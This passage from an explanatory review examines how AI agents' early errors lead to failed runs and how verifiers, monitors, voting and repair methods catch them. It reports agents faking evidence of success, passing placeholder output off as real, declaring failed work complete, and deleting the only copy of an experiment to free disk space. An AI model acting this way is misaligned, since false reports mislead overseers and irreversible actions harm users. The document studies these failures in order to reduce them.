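- **Step 23.** It ran `git add -A` to record the finished pages, and git replied that this was "not a git repository". This was the first visible sign, 21 steps after the error.

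The `cd` command also prints nothing when it succeeds, so the empty output didn't show whether it had worked. The agent could have checked at step 3 by running `pwd`, which prints the current folder. Its later steps would all have made sense if it had been inside the repository.

The lack of an error message at step 6 is harder to explain, because git normally prints one when these commands run outside a repository. The harness may not have captured it.

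The case also shows that lock-in has limits. An agent could presumably have copied the existing pages into the repository even at step 23, although Zhao and colleagues describe the work after step 6 as irreversible.

#### Early onset in other runs

Rahman and colleagues found that first mistakes came at a similar point in terminal tasks, at a median of step 7 in failed runs with a median length of 24 steps. In software engineering tasks, the median first mistake came at step 14, in runs with a median length of 23 steps. Most of those runs were past halfway before anything went wrong, so first mistakes do not always come early.

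The teams of agents that Wang and colleagues studied went wrong earlier, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In one of the two main systems, a fifth of the failures began before any work was done, because the managing agent garbled the task or gave the other agents a different one.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) locates the decisive step in each run by measuring how the run's value changes, rather than by having a reader judge in hindsight which step looks wrong. Across 47 trajectories, the median decisive step came 28% of the way through. Four runs lost the task within the first five steps, and none lost it only at the last step.

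### What goes wrong first

Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors by cause. They call a cause "epistemic" if the agent had the information it needed, or could have got it with a basic check, but ignored or misused it.

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| **Misuse of available information (epistemic)** | **57.9%** |
| Acting on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
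| Misreading output or an error message | 4.4% |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acting before a basic check | 3.7% |
| **Lack of knowledge or ability** | **32.8%** |
| Missing knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Sound strategy, badly carried out | 8.8% |
| **Obstacles in the environment and other causes** | **9.4%** |

In their example of an unverified assumption, an agent using Gemini had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared`. It tried `sudo`, a program that runs a command with administrator's rights, and got the message "sudo: not found", meaning the program was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission. It eventually built the folder inside its own home directory, set all the access rules there and confirmed that they were in place, even though this was the wrong folder.

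The transcript contained two clues. The home directory was `/root`, which normally belongs to the administrator, so the agent probably had full rights and did not need `sudo`. In its second step, the agent had also joined two commands with `&&`, the first to create `/srv/shared` and the second to run `sudo`. The shell runs the second command only if the first succeeds, so the error about `sudo` meant that the folder already existed.

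The epistemic category was the largest for every pairing of model and harness, with shares from 44% to 80%. But misusing information is hard to distinguish from lacking ability. An agent that knew more about shells would have understood what the `sudo` message implied, so a different annotator might have classified this error as a gap in knowledge.

Other evidence suggests a larger role for limited ability. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports on 6,028 runs in which leading models failed hard tasks. The most common failures were wrong factual answers, faulty algorithms and changes that broke hidden tests, which the paper interprets as a "capability gap". These labels describe what was wrong with the result, whereas Zhao and colleagues looked for what set off the error, so a failure labelled as a wrong answer could have started with a false assumption. The tasks were also chosen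 to be hard, and a model labelled most of the runs, with labels that agreed only moderately with human ones. The two findings can both be true, but the 57.9% should not be read as the share of failures that more careful checking would prevent.

Li and colleagues found that failing agents had more trouble using information than gathering it. In runs that solved the task, 22% of steps were ineffective, compared with 40% in runs that did not. The share of steps that made a correct change was 30% in successful runs and 21% in failed ones. Searching and reading were only slightly less useful in the failed runs, so the agents were still finding relevant information.

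In Rahman and colleagues' data, errors of reasoning and planning made up 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, rose from 24% of first mistakes to 45% of all mistakes. A person who skims a failed run will therefore see more bad commands than any other kind of mistake, even when the trouble began with a false belief several steps earlier.

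Another common cause of failure in the teams of agents was fabrication, such as stating a fact nobody had looked up or claiming a check nobody had done. It was the starting fault in 26% of their failures. In some runs, an agent passed the placeholder text `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY` to a tool as if it were a real key, and the tool reported success.

### How mistakes lead to more mistakes

Rahman and colleagues had a label for every step in two of their domains, so they could calculate how often a wrong step followed a correct one and how often it followed another wrong one.

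| Domain | Wrong after a correct step | Wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Terminal tasks | 5.3% | 58.1% |

The software-engineering figures in the earlier calculation about clustered errors fit the idea that mistakes cause further mistakes, but they probably overstate the effect. A hard task raises the risk of error at every step, so wrong steps would cluster in the same runs even if none caused another.

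The labelling adds to the effect. Most of the labels came from Li and colleagues, whose annotators started from a failing test and worked backwards, asking at each step which earlier decision had led to the error. This method is designed to find connected chains, and the annotators labelled ambiguous steps as incorrect. They also chose long runs with "clear failure cascades" for their benchmark. Rahman and colleagues checked the labels, but a different way of choosing and reading runs could give a smaller difference.

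A language model also sorted the mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. New mistakes made up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. This supports a causal link more directly, although two models that sorted the mistakes agreed only moderately.

The rates in the table also help explain why first mistakes come early in terminal tasks. If every step after a correct one has a 5.3% chance of being wrong, half of the 24-step runs that contain a mistake will have made their first by about step 9. The observed median was step 7. Early steps therefore need not be much riskier than later ones, since a constant risk will often produce a mistake well before the end. For software engineering, with a 3.0% chance and 23 steps, the same calculation gives about step 10, while the observed median was step 14. Mistakes there seem to become more likely later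 on, perhaps when the agent stops reading code and starts changing it.

#### What agents do after lock-in

In *Failure as a Process*, only 18% of the failed runs stopped soon after lock-in. The table shows the main activity in the remaining steps and each activity's share of all the work done after lock-in.

| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
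|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping soon afterwards | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairing the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Running checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claiming success with invented evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem had noticed that something was wrong but misdiagnosed the cause. They produced one plausible fix after another based on that misdiagnosis, and used more steps than any other group.

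Giving agents more steps did not help much either. Li and colleagues varied the step limit from 5 to 300. GPT-5's success rate rose from 38.7% with 10 steps to 47.1% with 40, and stayed there. The other models gained more at first, but their results also levelled off.

### Failed runs that look finished

In about 84% of the failed software-engineering and terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, the last step was labelled correct, so someone who looked only at the end of the run would see nothing wrong. Rahman and colleagues call these failures silent, though they may have produced error messages earlier in the run. Zhao and colleagues found a visible sign of error somewhere in 72% of their failed runs.

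In about 43% of failed runs, the annotators found no first mistake. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as diffuse, building up gradually without a single turning point. Because every step in these runs counts as correct, the last step does too, so these runs account for roughly half of the 84% that end silently.

Such runs might have failed gradually, or the annotators may have missed the mistake. In the 47 runs from *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, a human annotator answered "no mistake" seven times, although the measured curve yielded a decisive step for every run.

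A step counts as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence available, so a reasonable guess that turns out to be false does not count. The invoice agent applied the £500 limit to prices before tax, which was a sensible reading of the request. If the user had meant prices with tax, the run would have failed without containing a mistake.

Newer models still end many failed runs by declaring the work complete. In *EngiWorld* (2026), which tests agents on professional engineering software, GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 87% of its runs that scored zero, Claude Opus 5 in 74%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 40%. Most of the others ran out of turns. Stronger models are less likely to run out of turns, so unnoticed errors make up a larger share of their failures even if they don't make more false declarations in total.

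Some agents also invent evidence of success. *Failure as a Process* found this in 26% of failed runs, and in 15% of failed runs it was the main activity after lock-in. In 84% of the runs with invented evidence, the invention began at or after lock-in, so it usually hid an existing failure rather than causing it. Li and colleagues also report that agents often presented placeholder output as real results on types of task that none of their models could solve.

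An agent can pass a benchmark despite making a serious error. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent building a project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The project then built correctly, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. Across all the runs, a model found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. Human annotators had labeled 54% of these actions as correct, because the labels measured progress on the task rather than damage to anything else. Only 3 to 14 solved runs involved irreversible damage, depending on which model judged them.

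### Noticing a mistake and recovering from it

Agents can make errors and still complete a task. In *Failure as a Process*, agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed recovery attempts took a median of 12.

Error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But while recovery was still possible, agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that using a signal matters more than receiving one.

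Timing explains some of this gap. In many failed runs, including the "cd" run, the first visible sign of the error came after lock-in, so the agent had nothing to respond to before then. A fairer comparison would include only runs in which a sign appeared while repair was still possible.

Rahman and colleagues found that in runs where the agent made a mistake, it failed to solve the task 69.5% of the time and never acknowledged its first mistake in its text 38.5% of the time. When agents did acknowledge the mistake, they were usually reacting to an error message. With no visible error, they caught their mistake in only about one run in seven.

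#### Software engineering and terminal tasks

Two of the domains show opposite patterns that are not visible in the averages. In software engineering, the agents missed their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. On terminal tasks, which Rahman and colleagues call computer use, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time.

The researchers attribute this to feedback. Software projects usually come with tests. If an agent breaks something, a test fails, and the agent edits the code until the test passes, which confirms the repair. The agent can do all this without writing that its earlier step was wrong. On a terminal task, an error message may show that something has failed, but often nothing confirms that a repair has worked. The `sudo` agent got several error messages, but none were about the requirement it was about to miss.

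This explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody gave the terminal agents better tests to see whether they recovered more often. First mistakes also came later in software engineering, when more of the correct work was already in place. One of the three software engineering harnesses, OpenHands, does not record the agent's thoughts, which may make its agents seem less aware than they were. Rahman and colleagues present the findings on recovery and on differences between domains as directional.

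Within each domain, agents recovered from a mistake about as often whether or not they noticed it. In software engineering, the recovery rates were the same, and on terminal tasks they were 18% with noticing and 16% without. Most of the noticing happened on terminal tasks, where few agents recovered either way, so combining the domains misleadingly makes noticing look harmful.

### Why agents miss their mistakes

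One cause is that agents pay more attention to error messages than to whether a result makes sense. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested this by interfering with agents' tools. Six models worked on 24 tasks in simulated environments such as travel booking and share trading. In most trials, one tool call returned either an explicit error or a false value in the usual format, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

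| Result of the tool call | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
| Plausible but wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 26.8% |

Readers need the last row to interpret the other two, because agents sometimes report a problem when there is none. Three kinds of explicit error gave nearly identical rates, although each required a different response. Agents could sometimes have detected the false values from context, such as when a vehicle's fuel level exceeded the size of its tank. An instruction to check every result made no measurable difference, although Kraishan tried only one wording on two versions of one model.

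Models that reasoned before acting mentioned problems 9.3 percentage points less often than otherwise similar models, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered at about the same rate. The test counted only problems that an agent mentioned, so the models that reasoned first may have noticed problems without mentioning them.

False values are hard to catch because an agent has to compare them with something else in the context to spot them. Wang and colleagues found that agents often fail to make that comparison even when they have the evidence. In 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run ended. In 41 of those 68 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in another 19, an agent mentioned it but carried on as before, for a combined 88%. One agent noted that the distances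 to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

A false premise can have this effect even if the agent takes no further careless step. The later reasoning can be sound in itself, as with the wrong product in the pen example, so the agent sees no reason to return to the evidence. In 32 of the 68 runs, the contrary evidence was already there when the agent made the error, so the agents' failure to keep looking was only part of the problem.

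Agents can also notice a problem but keep the belief that caused it. In 29 of Wang and colleagues' runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem. In 14 others, an agent only expressed uncertainty, for example with "please verify", and no other agent followed up. The team responded in 34 runs, usually with a new plan or another attempt. Four of these responses removed part of the faulty belief or data, but none removed all of it. Typically, the team changed its next action but kept the wrong assumption, so it repeated the same loop in a different form, much like the coding agents that kept repairing the wrong problem.

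These figures come only from failed runs, so they show what happens when recovery fails but not how often agents ignore evidence in general. A team that used the evidence to correct its belief would often have succeeded, and its run would not be in the sample.

Sometimes an error goes unnoticed because the harness hides it. Wang and colleagues searched the raw records of 58 runs by a system called Magentic-One and found that 26 had crashed when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of them, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. The blocked request came from the coordinating agent, but the people who labelled these 25 runs for the original dataset blamed that agent in 4 of them and a different agent in the other 21.

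## Finding and repairing an early error

To recover from an early error, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, find the step that caused it, and correct all the later work that depends on it. An agent can do one of these and still fail at the next. Suppose Maria Lopez replies to the invoice agent that she wasn't expecting an invoice. The agent now knows there is a problem, but it may attribute the problem to step 3 and send her the café's other invoice, when the error was in step 2, where it chose the wrong Maria. Even if it finds that step and switches to Maria Chen, the invoices in its context still come from a search for Harbour Café, so it may send her the wrong document.

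### Models that check their own reasoning

In the 2023 paper *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to review their answers without telling them whether the answers were right. Accuracy usually fell, because the models changed more correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse. In some earlier reports of successful self-correction, researchers had used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising.

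*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location!*, by Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, reports that even GPT-4 was poor at finding the first wrong step in a chain of thought. When the researchers supplied the location of that step and had a model continue from there, many wrong answers became right.

Both papers tested models from before reinforcement learning on long traces became common. That training rewards a correct final answer, so it also rewards any rechecking that leads to one. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its R1-Zero model, trained this way, had learned to re-examine earlier steps without being shown how. The strongest models that von Recum and colleagues tested almost always recovered from planted wrong steps. Liao and colleagues, however, found that a long, coherent false start still lowered accuracy on hard problems.

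An agent also has to reason at the right moment. *PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that planned trips with extended reasoning switched on. All of the reasoning came in the first turn. In 99.2% of cases, the agent wrote its final plan without any reasoning, even though this step required combining more than 20 tool results. Raising the reasoning limit from 1,024 to 3,072 tokens brought no consistent gain, since the agents used only about 230. The setting may explain part of this, because some models can also reason after each tool result.

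#### Confidence as a warning

A model's own probabilities are a cheaper signal than another round of reasoning. Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*, calculated a confidence value for each token from the 20 likeliest candidates:

C = −(1/20) × (log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log P₂₀)

The value is high when one of the 20 candidates has nearly all the probability, because the other 19 are then very unlikely. The whole trace is divided into 16 stretches, and a small network uses the average value in each to decide whether to accept the answer, recheck the reasoning or try another approach.

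On competition maths, this method matched or beat a vote among 512 answers while using about 190 times fewer tokens. Answers that the network confidently accepted were right 92.6% of the time. But confidence was slightly higher in wrong traces than in correct ones at first and fell below it only near the end, so it gives little warning of an early error. Words such as "maybe" were also common in correct traces, so they did not help either. The method needs access to token probabilities and training problems with known answers.

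### Outside judges

A step-level verifier is a model that judges each step of another model's reasoning or of an agent's run. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues made the approach well known in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They collected human labels for about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to maths problems. A verifier trained on such labels picked out correct solutions better than one trained only on final answers.

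Agents are harder to judge, partly because a reasonable step may make no progress. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore had people label 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or wrong. Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning did best of the 20 models tested. It matched the human label on 81.6% of steps, but correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any error, in only 65.8% of runs.

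The labelling rule explains some of this gap. Annotators marked every later step that depended on a mistake as wrong, so a judge that detected the mistake late could still get many labels right. The judges were also biased towards labelling steps correct.

#### Six judges on longer runs

Rahman and colleagues had six leading models judge 1,423 finished runs, naming the first mistake in each or stating that there was none. In the table, "located" is the share of flawed runs in which the judge named the exact step. The last two columns show only whether the judge recognised that a software run contained a mistake.

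| Judge | Located, software | Located, terminal | Flawed software runs flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 70.6% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 62.1% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 31.7% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 82.0% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 66.2% | 63.7% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 73.6% | 58.2% |

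Many of the wrong guesses were close. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in 48.7% of the flawed software runs. Human annotators did not always agree on the exact step, so a perfect score is unrealistic. On the much shorter bioinformatics runs, GPT-5.5 located 63.2% of first mistakes.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it. They rely on the F1 score, which combines the last two columns into one number. The best F1 was 69.9% for software and 88.2% for terminal tasks. However, 51% of the software runs and 75% of the terminal runs contained a mistake, so a judge that flagged every run would score about 67.5% and 85.7%. Only one of the six judges beat this baseline on software, so detection was weak too. GPT-5.5 raised many false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed two thirds of the flawed runs.

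*Error Trace Regression* describes a statistical alternative that scores how unusual each step is compared with healthy runs and uses the scores to estimate where a run became likely to fail. The method found the root-cause step with a sensitivity of 0.81 on three agent benchmarks, compared with 0.47 for a method based on token probabilities. It needs a collection of healthy runs on similar tasks, and it could miss a mistake that looks ordinary, such as choosing the more plausible Maria.

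### Training a small verifier

Rahman and colleagues also trained a verifier, Scout, which has only 4 billion parameters. They had human labels for each step but no explanations, so they gave Gemini 3 Flash the runs and the labels and had it write an analysis of every step. They kept an analysis only if its verdicts matched all the labels. The researchers first trained Scout to imitate these analyses, using 1,904 runs, and then used reinforcement learning to reward it for writing its own analyses that agreed with the labels.

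The reward's design mattered because about 91% of the steps in the training data were correct. Let R_c be the recall for correct steps, which is the share of them that Scout labels as correct, and R_i the recall for wrong steps, which is the share of them that it labels as wrong. The table gives an example using an invented run of 27 correct steps and 3 wrong ones.

| Scout's labels | R_c | R_i | Average | Product |
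|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step correct | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Every step wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 24 of the 27 and 2 of the 3 labelled correctly | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Scout could earn half the reward without reading the run if the reward were the average, but the product gives it nothing unless it recognises steps of both kinds. Rewarding only a perfect set of labels would be even stricter, but Scout would then almost never earn a reward on a long run and would have little to learn from.

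The product has a similar weakness early in training. For each run, Scout writes four analyses, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. If none of the four finds a wrong step, all the products are zero and there is nothing to strengthen. The full reward for a flawed run therefore includes a second part:

reward = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × (1 if Scout correctly calls the run flawed, otherwise 0)

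In a run without mistakes, R_i has no meaning, so Scout earns the first part only by labelling every step correct.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout locates mistakes better than the much larger judges. Its effect on task success, though, comes from choosing among finished runs. An agent attempts each task several times, Scout scores the runs, and the software keeps the one with the best score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised success from 81.8% to 90.2%, a gain of seven or eight of the 89 tasks, while using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the selector reached 84.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, success rose only from 75.6% to 78.0%. Most of Scout's training runs came from terminal tasks.

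Choosing among several runs does not repair the errors in any of them. It multiplies the computation by the number of attempts, and it fails when every attempt has failed. It also requires that the attempts have no effects outside a test environment. The invoice agent, for example, could not email five versions to customers and then keep the best one.

### Catching the error during the run

Both Scout and the six judges read runs that had already ended. To test whether a monitor could step in earlier, *Failure as a Process* had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the first part of a run and decide whether the run had passed lock-in. The test used 2,659 partial runs from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

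The monitor's alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of locked-in runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's core requirements. Its median lead time was zero, and it flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in.

The requirements helped most in catching errors that looked normal without them. The share caught rose from 3% to 22% for agents that had ignored a stated requirement, but only from 38% to 42% for failures caused by the environment, which usually showed in the agent's behaviour.

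A monitor's lead time depends partly on what it is asked to detect. A monitor that correctly reports when lock-in has passed will not raise an alarm before then. One that looked for the first mistake might give more warning, although many failed runs left no time to act between the decisive error and lock-in. A live monitor also needs extra computation because it must repeatedly reread the run as it grows.

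### Repairing a run from the faulty step

Zhang and colleagues designed their PIVOT system to cover all three tasks. The agent writes a plan before it acts and is then prompted to compare the results with the plan. When it finds the earliest step that the evidence does not support, it keeps the work before that step and redoes the rest. Finally, it checks the answer against every requirement in the request.

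The researchers ran PIVOT in two ways: either the agent judged for itself which requirements it had missed, or the benchmark's scoring program listed them without explaining how to meet them. The table shows the results with Claude Opus 4.6. The travel figures are a composite score, and the others are shares of tasks completed correctly.

| Task | Plain ReAct | PIVOT, judging itself | PIVOT, with exact feedback |
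|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86.0% | 89.3% | 96.2% |
| Shopping | 50.8% | 55.8% | 98.3% |
| GAIA | 57.0% | 64.8% | 71.5% |

In the shopping tasks, the agent could repair nearly every fault once it knew what was wrong, but it found few by itself. This resembles the result from Tyen and colleagues, although the models are years apart. The last column is an upper limit, because the program that gave the feedback also awarded the score. Real users seldom have such a program. On GAIA, even exact feedback helped less, since many failures came from facts the agent's search tools could not find.

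#### Where the repair should start

Zhang and colleagues looked for the point of no return in failed travel plans by keeping the first k steps and letting another agent continue. If that agent could still meet the broken requirement, the error could still be repaired at that step. In the 20 cases where they could locate the point of no return, it came in the middle of the run 14 times, at the first step 4 times and at the last step twice. A single attempt at this test came within one step of the majority result only 63% of the time, so even rerunning the agent locates the point with some uncertainty.

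In 27 failed plans, a value contradicted a tool's output. Each time, the agent had retrieved the correct value but wrote the wrong one while assembling the final plan. Correcting that value may not fix the plan if earlier choices depend on it or have already ruled out a valid plan.

When both used the same diagnosis, repairing the existing run scored 5.6 points higher than planning again from the beginning. A local repair can still produce a plan in which every step is sound but the total goes over budget, so PIVOT checks the whole plan at the end. Removing that final check lowered the travel score by an average of 13.3 points, while removing the stage that locates the error lowered it by 4.2.

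Those figures do not show how much each stage would add by itself. With Claude Opus 4.6, removing the plan, the repair stage or the final check left the agent 8 to 10 points below plain ReAct, so using an incomplete version of PIVOT can be worse than not using it at all.

#### Corrections that do harm

A critic that finds fault with correct work can lower the score, as in the 2023 self-correction tests. Zhang and colleagues saw this with SE-Agent, another system that revises an agent's runs. As the underlying model got stronger, the share of the critic's objections that were justified fell from 99% to 49%. With Claude Opus 4.6, SE-Agent made 95 unnecessary corrections, and 40 of them lowered the score. In one pattern, it replaced a poor flight but lost attractions or made the transfers impossible when it rewrote the plan.

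*ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares ReAct with Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and then tries again. Of the faults injected into the agents' work, ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 (80.9%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67.3%). Reflexion also made more extra tool calls per fault (1.8 compared with 1.2). *ReliabilityBench* suggests that ReAct's simpler retries explain the difference. With so few faults, though, a gap this large in recovery rates would arise by chance about one time in eight.

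A simple retry may be the right response to a temporary fault, since reflection then only adds work and a chance to misdiagnose the cause. Reflection may do better when it concerns the state of the task. *ReflAct* (2025) describes an agent that repeatedly compares its current state with its goal. Across 134 ALFWorld tasks, it was never the only agent to fail a task, while ReAct failed some that an agent without written reasoning had solved. The two tests used different tasks and different kinds of reflection, so they do not settle whether reflection helps in general.

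### Voting on every step

Another approach is to catch each error before the next step uses it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this with the Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system correctly made all 1,048,575 moves needed to solve the puzzle with 20 discs.

Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs, and the model returned the next move and the new position. Because the prompt left out the long history of moves, the model had no record of past errors to imitate, much as when Sinha and colleagues removed old turns from the context.

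For every move, the software collected answers until one was ahead of all others by k votes. Suppose a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong answer it can lose to. The right answer then wins with probability

P(step correct) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

and the chance of getting all s steps right is this number to the power of s. The table gives the chance of solving the whole 20-disc puzzle.

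| Accuracy of one answer | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | practically 0% | practically 0% | practically 0% | practically 0% | 98% |
| 99% | practically 0% | practically 0% | 34% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | practically 0% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A lead of 1 means accepting the first answer. For the same chance of success, the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a task a thousand times as long would need a lead of 4 instead of 3.

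Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and set the lead to 3. Most moves needed three answers, so the total was a little over three million calls.

The subtasks have to be tiny for this to be affordable, because two answers that each covered many moves would seldom agree in full. According to the paper's cost formula, with 99% accuracy per move, the whole solution would cost about 2.7 times as much with answers of 100 moves as with single moves, and about 23,000 times as much with answers of 1,000 moves.

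#### When voting works

Voting over repeated samples works reliably only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If each sample has less than a 50% chance of being right and the wrong samples all give the same answer, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick that wrong answer.

The errors must also be largely independent. In a trial, the researchers ran the same 10,000 moves twice, and no move was wrong both times. In the full puzzle, though, more moves were wrong in both of the first two answers than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

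The software reduced these shared errors by discarding as suspicious any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. An earlier version tried to repair badly formatted answers instead, which let more shared errors through.

The puzzle also suits the method unusually well, because every step is known in advance, has one right answer and depends only on the current position. The prompt also supplied the strategy. Voting would probably not have helped the invoice agent choose the right Maria. Only the user knew which Maria they meant, so the model could make the same plausible assumption every time it was asked.

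### Regenerating part of a trace

Repeated answers can also indicate which traces to trust. Iwase and colleagues found that when a model rewrites the last quarter of a trace, right answers recur more often than wrong ones, and they based a voting rule on this difference. In the version with the strongest weighting, an answer gets a full vote if it appears in both the original and the new ending, and an eighth of a vote if it appears in only one.

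GPT-OSS-120B's results on olympiad science questions show how this can overturn a majority. Right answers recurred 66% of the time and wrong ones 22.3%. Imagine 100 traces for a question with only two possible answers, of which 30 are right and 70 wrong. An ordinary vote picks the wrong answer. About 20 of the right traces repeat their answer, compared with about 16 of the wrong ones. When the two endings disagree, each answer gets an eighth of a vote, so these traces cancel out and the right answer wins. At these rates, it wins whenever more than about 25% of the first answers are right:

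0.223 / (0.66 + 0.223) ≈ 0.25

With an ordinary vote, the threshold is 50%. Real questions have many possible wrong answers, so the exact threshold applies only to this simplified case.

Across five models and four benchmarks, the method nearly matched the accuracy at which ordinary voting levels off, using a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. It helped little where a single answer was already almost as accurate as a vote, and for one model on one maths competition it needed more tokens than ordinary voting. It also fails if a wrong belief in the first three quarters of the reasoning leads every new ending to the same wrong answer. The method works as described only when the software can regenerate the text and compare the answers.

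### Tests, assumptions and fresh starts

Ordinary software can do some of the checking more reliably than another model. A test suite, for example, can reveal a fault and confirm its repair. However, someone has to write the tests, and they catch only the faults they cover. An agent may also pass the tests without doing the task.

An agent can easily check some assumptions before acting, such as which folder it is in. *Failure as a Process* recommends such checks for assumptions on which later work depends. A general instruction to check every result made no measurable difference in Kraishan's experiment, so it may be better for a harness to require specific checks at specific points, such as asking the user to confirm the recipient before an email is sent. Each check adds a step or interrupts someone. Required checks also don't cover assumptions that nobody has recognised, such as the invoice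 agent's treatment of tax.

If a repair takes a long time, starting again may be better. *Failure as a Process* suggests limiting the effort spent on repair, because successful recoveries were usually short. A fresh start removes the false belief from the context, but the harness also has to undo what the agent did. Pakhomov and colleagues found that cleaning the history made results worse when the wrong value was still in the outside world. The harness can often restore files and databases from a saved copy, but it cannot recall a sent email.

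The harness must also choose how far back to go. Restoring a copy saved after the first mistake also restores the mistake, and the best judges could identify the exact step where it occurred in fewer than a third of the longer runs. Restarting from the beginning avoids that problem but discards all the work done so far, and the new attempt may still fail for the same reason.
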